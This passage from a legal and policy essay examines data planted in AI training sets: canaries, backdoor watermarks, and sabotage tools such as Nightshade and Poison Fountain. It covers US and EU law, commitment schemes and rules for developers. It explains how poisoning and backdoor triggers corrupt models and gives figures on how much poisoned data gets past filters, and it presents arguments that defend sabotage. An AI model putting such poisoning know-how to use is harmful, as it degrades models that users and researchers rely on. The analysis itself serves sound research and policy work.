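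*Van Buren* didn't change the ban on causing damage. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues applied that ban to eight kinds of attack on AI systems in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). They concluded that membership inference causes no damage, because asking a model questions doesn't impair it. They thought poisoning probably does violate the ban, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users' messages. Trolls taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

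The people who corrupted Tay sent their messages directly to Microsoft, whereas a publisher who plants a mark puts it on her own page, and a developer's crawler collects it. She could argue that the developer caused the transmission by requesting the page, and authorised what followed by choosing to train on it. A prosecutor could answer that she "causes" a transmission by leaving a file where she knows a crawler will collect it. No court appears to have decided this point. If courts sided with the publisher, the Act would hardly ever apply to planting on one's own site, even when the purpose was sabotage. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on what she planted.

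A random canary would be the hardest mark to call damage, because it should leave the model's other answers unchanged. A developer could argue that a thousand nonsense passages make its dataset worse, and that this falls under "any impairment". But a publisher who only wants to recognise her own article doesn't intend to impair anything, and under the Act, the cost of removing the passages counts as "loss", which is separate from damage.

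A backdoor watermark is more doubtful because its owner does intend to change the model's answers. DyePack, for example, trains models to give wrong answers to benchmark questions that contain a certain phrase. Siva Kumar and colleagues define poisoning as contaminating the training phase to get an intended result, which would cover DyePack. The benchmark's makers could reply that the model still works normally for everyone who doesn't use their phrase. The owner of a domain watermark could add that the mark makes the model correctly classify pictures it would otherwise get wrong.

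A court would have to decide what the "integrity" of a program means. Most backdoor watermarks do little or no damage if it means that the program works properly, but all of them do some if it means that nobody has altered the program without permission. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote an earlier description of damage as a loss of "completeness or usability", which favours watermark owners, but the same passage also includes corrupted files. No court appears to have applied either meaning to a trained model.

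Sabotage is the clearest case. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that gives website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages, so that AI crawlers will collect it. Someone who joins to ruin AI models would have trouble denying intent. Prosecutors might struggle to show that her page damaged any particular model, since developers combine text from millions of sites. But attempting the offence is also a crime, so she could be convicted even if the poison failed.

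Bick (2024) calls poisoning AI a "legal self-help technique" for protecting data and programs. The Act has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but none for people protecting their own work. An artist who alters her pictures so that models can't learn her style would have to argue that she didn't cause the transmission, that the developer authorised it, or that a model's failure to learn from her pictures isn't damage. The last argument seems quite strong when the model's other abilities are unchanged.

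The penalties depend largely on the harm. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, or if an attempt would have caused one. These harms include losses of $5,000 in a year, a change to someone's medical diagnosis or treatment, a threat to public safety and damage to ten or more protected computers. Otherwise, the maximum is usually one year. A developer can also sue over most of the same harms, within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

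A company that had to retrain a large model would easily pass the $5,000 threshold, because the Act counts the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system. The developer's main difficulty would be proving damage and intent. The Act is therefore closest to the view that planted data should be judged by what it makes a model do, but it also requires proof of the planter's purpose. Neither owning the page nor using an attacker's technique determines by itself whether the planter is guilty.

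### Whether developers may strip marks

A developer that finds a canary can usually delete it without breaking American law, although a publisher could raise two objections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

Section 1202 of the DMCA prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. As *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the person removing it must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. This is difficult to prove.

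The statute's definition of this information includes titles, the names of authors and copyright owners, terms of use, and identifying numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. A publisher who attaches a random nine-digit number to each article could argue that it is an identifying number. But if she keeps its meaning secret, nobody else can look up what it refers to. She would have a stronger argument if she listed the number beside the article's title in a public catalogue, but developers could then use the catalogue to find and remove her marks. No court appears to have ruled on a hidden canary.

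A recent dispute over web addresses comes fairly close. Emmerich, a newspaper publisher, sued Particle, the company behind the news app NewsBreak, for showing its articles under Particle's own addresses. According to the Fifth Circuit opinion, Emmerich argued that the original addresses were copyright management information and that Particle had removed them. The district court rejected this argument. In August 2026 the appeals court suggested that an address could sometimes qualify, according to *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test* (Tushnet, 2026).

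Tushnet, who filed a brief in the case, doubts that removing web addresses as a general practice should break the law. She compares it to stripping metadata, the details stored inside a photo file. Courts have allowed such stripping even though metadata sometimes includes copyright information. If she is right, a developer that runs every page through a filter for duplicates or odd strings should be safe when the filter happens to delete a mark. A developer that searched for a particular publisher's marks to hide its use of that publisher's articles would have a weaker defense.

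Even then, the publisher's claim would fail unless there was an infringement for the developer to conceal. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the DMCA's purpose as maintaining copyright liability in a digital world. If a court decides that training on the articles was fair use, removing a mark from them conceals no liability.

The best-known attempt to use section 1202 against AI developers has failed. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because AI models trained on their code produced similar code without the copyright information. The appeal concerned whether section 1202 has an "identicality" requirement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*). Before the ruling, EFF explained that many courts apply the section only when someone removes information from an existing work, not when a new work merely lacks it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals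 court for California and other western states, rejected the programmers' claim on 16 September 2026. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the judges agreed with EFF's brief. The technology industry group CCIA, which had also filed a brief, welcomed the decision as one that "saves AI Training" (*Doe v. Github*, 2026).

This ruling probably doesn't settle what happens when a developer deletes a mark before training. The programmers complained about new code that a model had written, whereas a developer who cuts a canary out of a stored article changes a copy of an existing work. A Los Angeles artist has brought a claim closer to the second situation, alleging that Meta removed copyright information from art used to train AI. A federal judge dismissed the claim in August 2026 but gave the artist a chance to correct it, according to Law360's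 *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

The publisher could also object that deleting a canary counts as circumvention. Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Deleting a canary shouldn't count, because a canary doesn't control access. Anyone who opens the page can read the article with or without it. A paywall does control access, and Reddit's complaint argues that the measures it and Google use against scrapers do too.

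Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) opposes extending section 1201 in this way. The group would prefer that victims of harmful scraping sue under contract or tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where they would have to show actual harm. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists breach of contract among the claims scrapers may face, along with copyright infringement and violations of the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Genius sued for breach of contract and lost, so a site that doesn't own its users' writing can't count on a contract claim.

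### What developers must do about planted data

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams, must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks meant to manipulate the training data. The word "attacks" implies hostile intent, but the article has no exception for audit marks. A provider that can't tell a publisher's backdoor watermark from an attacker's backdoor therefore has a good legal reason to remove both.

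The Act originally set Article 15 to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose language model isn't a high-risk system just because someone could use it to screen applicants, so its developer may have no duty under Article 15.

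Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has separately required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

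A hidden canary can't serve as an opt-out, because developers can't respect a request they can't recognise. The owner should state the opt-out openly, in a form that crawlers can read, and could use the canary to check whether developers obey it. Owners will usually still need the canary despite the public summary. Under the Commission's template, large developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, so a small site may not appear even if a developer copied all of it.

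California's AB 412 would go much further and require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works used to train generative AI. The bill stalled in 2025 and was before the state senate's privacy committee in June 2026, when EFF argued that developers couldn't comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against. Software companies can register code without making it public, and a story on a message board may have no information about who owns it. EFF expects large companies to hire lawyers and small developers to give up. It notes on Techdirt that recent amendments exempt universities and government bodies, but not hobbyists or most non-profits.

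These objections are strongest for text scraped from the open web. A developer that has downloaded a collection of novels could list most of the titles fairly easily. If the bill became law, novelists would have less need for traps, though a trap could still reveal a book that a developer had left off its list.

Official US security advice doesn't bind private developers, and that includes the 2025 guidance from the National Security Agency and the FBI against storing suspicious data. NIST's classification of poisoning attacks is also voluntary, and it sorts them partly by effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, targeted poisoning changes its answers to a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it respond to a trigger. A further category, model poisoning, covers attacks that tamper with the model itself.

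A backdoor watermark works the way NIST describes backdoor poisoning, but its owner isn't an adversary in the ordinary sense, and NIST has no separate category for such owners. The security agencies and the EU AI Act don't distinguish audit marks from attacks either. A developer that follows this advice will delete a publisher's canary along with an attacker's trigger, and none of it requires the developer to tell the publisher what it found.

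## What rules should govern planted data

American law usually allows a developer to delete a publisher's mark without telling anyone, and neither American nor European law has rules for how publishers should plant marks responsibly. Researchers have proposed rules for developers and publishers, but they wrote several of them for disputes over stolen models rather than training data.

### Rules for planters

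Designers of harmless marks want planters to limit the payload. Guo and colleagues set the strictest standard with their domain watermark, which makes a model correctly recognise pictures it would otherwise get wrong. A looser standard would also allow random strings, which make no claim anyone could believe, but would still forbid a stamp that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

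The bixonimania experiment suggests another rule, although its team didn't propose one. Planters should keep false statements and wrong answers out of anything people rely on for their safety, such as medical advice or code that runs on other people's computers. Under this rule, a medical publisher could still hide a random number in its pages, but the makers of a medical benchmark couldn't use DyePack, which records wrong answers as correct.

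Planters also need a dated record of what they planted. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) points out that existing schemes for proving ownership of a dataset assume the owner can show her mark came first. Most datasets are files behind a web link, with no permanent record of when anyone added a mark.

Finally, planters could disclose their marks. Zhu, Yu and Gao think planters should tell authorised users. A stricter rule would require planters to tell everyone after a fixed time. This rule is an inference from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the company a set period to fix it before they publish.

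### A commitment, step by step

A commitment lets an owner keep a mark secret and later prove that she chose it in advance. A local newspaper could use one when testing whether developers train on its articles.

1. The newspaper draws a nine-digit number at random, say 704118562. It also draws a much longer random number, called a nonce, and writes down its test: an examiner will compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on 9,999 others, and the newspaper will accuse the developer only if the real one has the lowest loss.
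2. It feeds all three into a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code somewhere that records the date.
3. It hides the nine-digit number in its articles.
4. In a dispute, the developer gives the model to a neutral examiner. The newspaper then reveals the number, the nonce and the test.
5. The examiner recalculates the code, checks that it matches the published one, and runs the test.

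In symbols, the published code is

c = H(r, n, T)

where H is the hash function, r the canary, n the nonce and T the description of the test. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from c or find a different r, n and T that give the same code. The nonce is necessary because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers. Without it, a developer could hash every one of them in minutes on an ordinary computer and see which matched. A nonce of 128 random bits raises the number of combinations by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁸.

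Most of these steps come from work on watermarked models. *DAWN* (2019) has owners post their codes on a public bulletin board, and *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) suggests a public ledger or a trusted authority. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends including the test and its threshold in the commitment, so an owner can't relax them after seeing the result.

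The neutral examiner helps both sides. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) describes a judge, an outside party trusted by both sides, who can have access to the whole model. The examiner can therefore calculate losses that the developer hides from the public, without showing the newspaper the model. The order of the fourth step is an inference, but it seems important. If the newspaper revealed its number first, the developer could train the model to forget that number before handing the model over.

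### What a commitment proves

A match proves that the newspaper had fixed its number and test by the publication date, so it can't have chosen them to fit the answers of a model released later.

The match doesn't prove that the newspaper drew the number at random. It might have picked 123456789, which any model could easily predict. One remedy is for the newspaper to commit to a secret key, wait for a public random event such as a lottery draw, and calculate the canary from the key and the winning numbers. This prevents the newspaper from choosing the canary, while outsiders still need the key to work it out.

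A match also doesn't rule out that the owner made many commitments and revealed only one that matched by chance. If she made 1,000 commitments, each tested at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, she would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match. A register that listed every commitment under its owner's name would let the examiner account for this.

Rival claims can also arise, for instance if someone finds the canary on the newspaper's site and registers it as their own. *DAWN* gives priority to the earliest commitment, whereas *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* treats the outcome as inconclusive if more than one claim passes the test. *DAWN*'s rule suits random canaries better, because two people would almost never generate the same one independently. But if the newspaper plants the canary before registering it, a thief could register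 it first and win, so the newspaper should publish its commitment before the canary.

A valid commitment and a positive test don't show that the developer copied the newspaper's own page, or that the newspaper planted nothing else. They also aren't evidence that the planted data is harmless, since an attacker can commit to a malicious trigger too. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* would let an auditor report which claimant the technical evidence favours, but not who legally owns the model.

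### Secrecy against disclosure

Developers need to know what a mark is before they train, which conflicts with owners' need to keep it secret until they have tested the model. Li and colleagues make secrecy a design requirement for dataset watermarks, which "should not attract the attention of adversaries". If the newspaper published its canary on the first day, a developer could tell it apart from an attack, but could also delete it and train on the article anyway.

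A commitment doesn't resolve this conflict, because a developer that finds the published hash can tell that someone has a secret, but not whether the secret is a harmless number or a command that takes over a computer.

The newspaper could announce what type of mark its pages contain without giving the number. This might deter cautious developers, but it would tell less scrupulous ones roughly what to look for. The announcement might also be false, so it can't give developers a reason to keep text they would otherwise discard.

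One compromise is delayed disclosure. The newspaper could use a new canary each year and publish the old ones after, say, two years. That would give it time to test models trained on the articles, and archives could then remove the canaries from their copies. A developer could avoid detection by storing the articles until the list came out, but its model would then be learning from old news. The right delay depends on how long developers take to release models after collecting text. A fixed period would suit a newspaper better than a novelist, whose book doesn't go out of date.

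Disclosure works only for marks with a harmless payload. Once an owner publishes the trigger of a backdoor watermark, anyone can use it on models that are already in use. If the trigger makes an image classifier misread signs, disclosure creates the danger it was meant to reduce. A planter who expects to publish her marks therefore has a reason to limit what they do.

### Rules for developers

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose that whenever developers publish a model's score on a public benchmark, they should either release the training data or report how much of the benchmark was in it. This rule doesn't require anyone to plant data. They compare it to the statistical convention of publishing confidence intervals with results. In one of their examples, GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems in a set from before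 2021 and none in a newer set. Readers who saw only the overall score would have had no reason to suspect that the model had memorised the older answers.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, counting only results published before September 2024, and found enough published information on nine of them. Four of these had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had described their own checks. This standard was lenient, because the researchers didn't assess the quality of those checks.

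There seems to be no newer count of the same kind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, still lists overlap reporting as a weakness. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index changed some of its questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* site has a more informative comparison of the six companies in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among them in 2023 and fifth and sixth in 2025. IBM, whose Granite model had no overlap analysis in the 2024 count, scored 95 on the 2025 index, so a large company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business.

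Overlap reports help benchmark makers but not novelists or newspapers. A publisher would learn more from a filtering report that listed which sites the developer collected, how many pages it kept from each, and how many passages its filters cut from those pages. Such a report would extend the proposal by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, which does not include it.

Developers could also agree to honour canary strings by excluding documents that contain them from training. They would lose little data, even if this also removed blog posts that only quote a string. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues value the strings as a check on developers' own figures, but warn that benchmark makers use them inconsistently and that anyone who reposts the questions can easily remove them. Honouring the strings would therefore reduce contamination, but developers would still need to report it.

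A developer that removes a publisher's canary should arguably keep evidence of the removal. This, too, is an inference. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* recommends that auditors consider training records and other documents alongside the watermark. A log of removed passages would be one such record. Keeping it need not conflict with the security agencies' advice against storing suspicious data, since the developer could store the log separately from its training data. If the newspaper later revealed its canary, the examiner could search the log for it.

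The log should contain the removed text itself, not only its hash. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that hashes depend on exact wording, so if a filter cut one extra word along with the canary, the hash of the removed text wouldn't match the hash of the canary. The paper also mentions a more ambitious idea, in which a developer commits to its whole dataset before training and then proves that every training step used only that data. This would prevent a developer from forging a training log afterwards, but the paper presents it as a research topic rather than a rule companies could follow now.

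The weakness of a removal log is that the developer would be collecting evidence against itself. Few companies would do this without a legal duty or an outside examiner who could check the log against the raw crawl.

### The case for damaging plants

All these rules assume that the planter only wants to detect training. Some people instead want to make unauthorised training costly, and their best argument is that gentler measures have failed. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and their colleagues at the University of Chicago make this argument for Nightshade, a free program that alters artists' pictures so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them.

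Nightshade can change a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but an image generator processes it as a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator draws cats when users ask for dogs. The attack needs few pictures because even a huge dataset contains relatively little about any one subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions mentioned dogs, and 0.04% mentioned fantasy. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) could usually make the generator Stable Diffusion XL draw cows instead of cars by using 50 altered pictures. When they attacked 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the generator also got noticeably worse at drawing subjects they hadn't attacked.

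Nightshade's developers argue that artists have no other effective protection. Opt-out lists and robots.txt are voluntary, small companies have little reason to obey them, and nobody can reliably check who does. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, give this complaint some support, citing a report that 30% of web scrapes violate robots.txt. Nightshade affects only companies that use the pictures. Zhao told Marketplace (2024) that the aim was to make unlicensed training so expensive that companies would consider paying artists, not necessarily to break models. Shan and colleagues add that a company that learned to detect the pictures would still have to leave them out, which is what the artists had asked for. They also informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI before publishing.

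Poison Fountain applies the idea to text and code, but for a different purpose. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project appeared in January 2026 and that its members say they work for large American AI companies. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that the project wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register that weapons are the only option left because regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

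Three academics at Monash University defend this kind of action more generally in an article that Stuff (2026) republished. They compare data poisoning to sabotage by workers in labour disputes, such as hotel staff putting salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that poisoning may be justified civil disobedience, even where it is illegal, if companies violate people's rights with the state's approval.

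Unauthorised scraping is a much better argument for Nightshade than for Poison Fountain. An artist who alters her own pictures harms companies that take them. Poison Fountain's members want to damage AI whether or not a company has paid to license its data, so their case depends on the claim that AI threatens humanity. Someone who accepts that claim may find sabotage proportionate.

*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a forum add-on independent of the project, fits the artists' argument better than the project does. By default, it lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt, so crawlers that respect the file never collect them. The project's own feed has no such exception. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the feed returned poisoned text for every address they tried, even robots.txt.

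### Harm to users and open research

People who use a damaged model usually had no part in collecting its training data. The Monash academics acknowledge that users trust AI too much, so making its answers worse could add to the harms that the protesters oppose. TechRadar also warns of collateral damage from the movement. Anyone might set off Nightshade by typing an ordinary word such as "dog", whereas a backdoor needs a special trigger.

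AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false claim probably came from pages the system retrieved rather than from its training data.

Planted data may hurt researchers who depend on free data more than it hurts the largest companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for output from anti-AI tools that people had disclosed on Reddit. They found 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 550 from two crawler traps, which feed scrapers endless pages of nonsense. They also found one crawler-trap page in FineWeb, a cleaned public dataset that many researchers use. A wealthy company can hire people to check its data or buy licensed text, but a university group often has to use the public dataset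 as it is.

Website owners who use Poison Fountain also can't follow the proposed rules for planters. The tool generates new text for every request, so owners can't record or disclose what they planted, and archives can't find copies by searching for a known passage. Its developer released 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each one changed what participating sites served without any action by their owners.

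### Whether damaging plants work at scale

Nightshade works in the laboratory, but developers can now undo it. In 2025 the University of Cambridge announced LightShed, a method that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the alterations. This undermines the claim that detection would at least keep the pictures out of training, because developers can clean them and use them. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed several other kinds of protection by prompting ordinary image generators to clean up the pictures.

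Artists have downloaded Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, almost nine million times. The downloads show that many people want protection, but not that any commercial generator has got worse. Cleaning millions of pictures costs money, so Nightshade may still achieve a little of what Zhao wanted.

The evidence that Poison Fountain's data can get past filters is stronger for code than for text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 164 of its code samples by hand and found faults in 66.5%, mostly broken logic or misuse of real programming tools. When they ran its code through the public filters behind StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters check whether code looks normal but don't test whether it works. Only 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text passed FineWeb's filters, and 0.1% passed those of DCLM, another public dataset.

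Getting past the filters matters only if developers collect the material, and 14 documents in six months is very few. All 14 came from the project's own feed. The researchers also checked one independent website that served the poison, and Common Crawl had no record of the site. StarCoder2's developers trained on code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a repository. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but their owners don't publish what they store.

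The Monash article overstates what Souly and colleagues found when it says that 250 documents could compromise models of any size. Their 250 documents all taught a model the same response to one phrase. Poison Fountain's documents contain thousands of unrelated mistakes, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on them, so nobody knows how many it would take to make a model write worse code.

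Protesters who post on other people's sites would also need to make many attempts. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts through web comments would get text into a training set. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 72% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. At that rate, planting 250 documents would require attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could manage this, but a few volunteers probably couldn't.

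### Comparing the rules

The proposals differ in who pays, who can cheat, how easily a small creator can follow them, and how they affect open datasets. Most of the entries below are inferences because few of these rules have been tried.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Who can cheat | Small creators | Open datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a secret mark and reveal it in a dispute | The owner, and whoever pays the examiner | Owners who hide failed tests, and developers who alter the model | Can publish a hash for free, but may not afford an examiner | Contain unexplained marks until a dispute |
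| Publish marks after a fixed time | Owners, who must keep replacing them | Developers who wait for the list | Can comply if there is a simple public register | Can remove old marks |
| Honour canary strings | Developers, slightly | Developers who ignore them, and people who repost files without them | Need to add only one line | Can apply the same filter |
| Report train-test overlap | Developers | Developers who choose a flattering method | Have nothing to do unless they train models | Let anyone check the figures |
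| Keep a log of removed marks | Developers | Developers who leave things out | Need an examiner to search it | Could publish the log with the data |
| Allow damaging plants | Developers, users and researchers | Attackers who pose as protesters | Can use free tools | Take in errors that their filters miss |

Small creators have the most trouble with commitments, although the hash itself costs nothing. A novelist needs a mark strong enough to detect and an examiner willing to test the model, and she may not be able to get either. An authors' association could keep the register and pay for one examination on behalf of many members, though the developer would probably want a say in choosing the examiner.

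Open datasets are a special case because their owners publish the text. A newspaper that wants to know whether its articles are in FineWeb can search for them without needing a canary. Secret marks are useful against developers who hide their data, but they also end up in open datasets. The newspaper could ask Common Crawl's crawler to skip its marked pages, but the archive would lose the articles as well as the marks. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call this kind of self-protection "defensive enclosure" and fear that it will leave the web's best material to rights holders and the large companies that can pay them.
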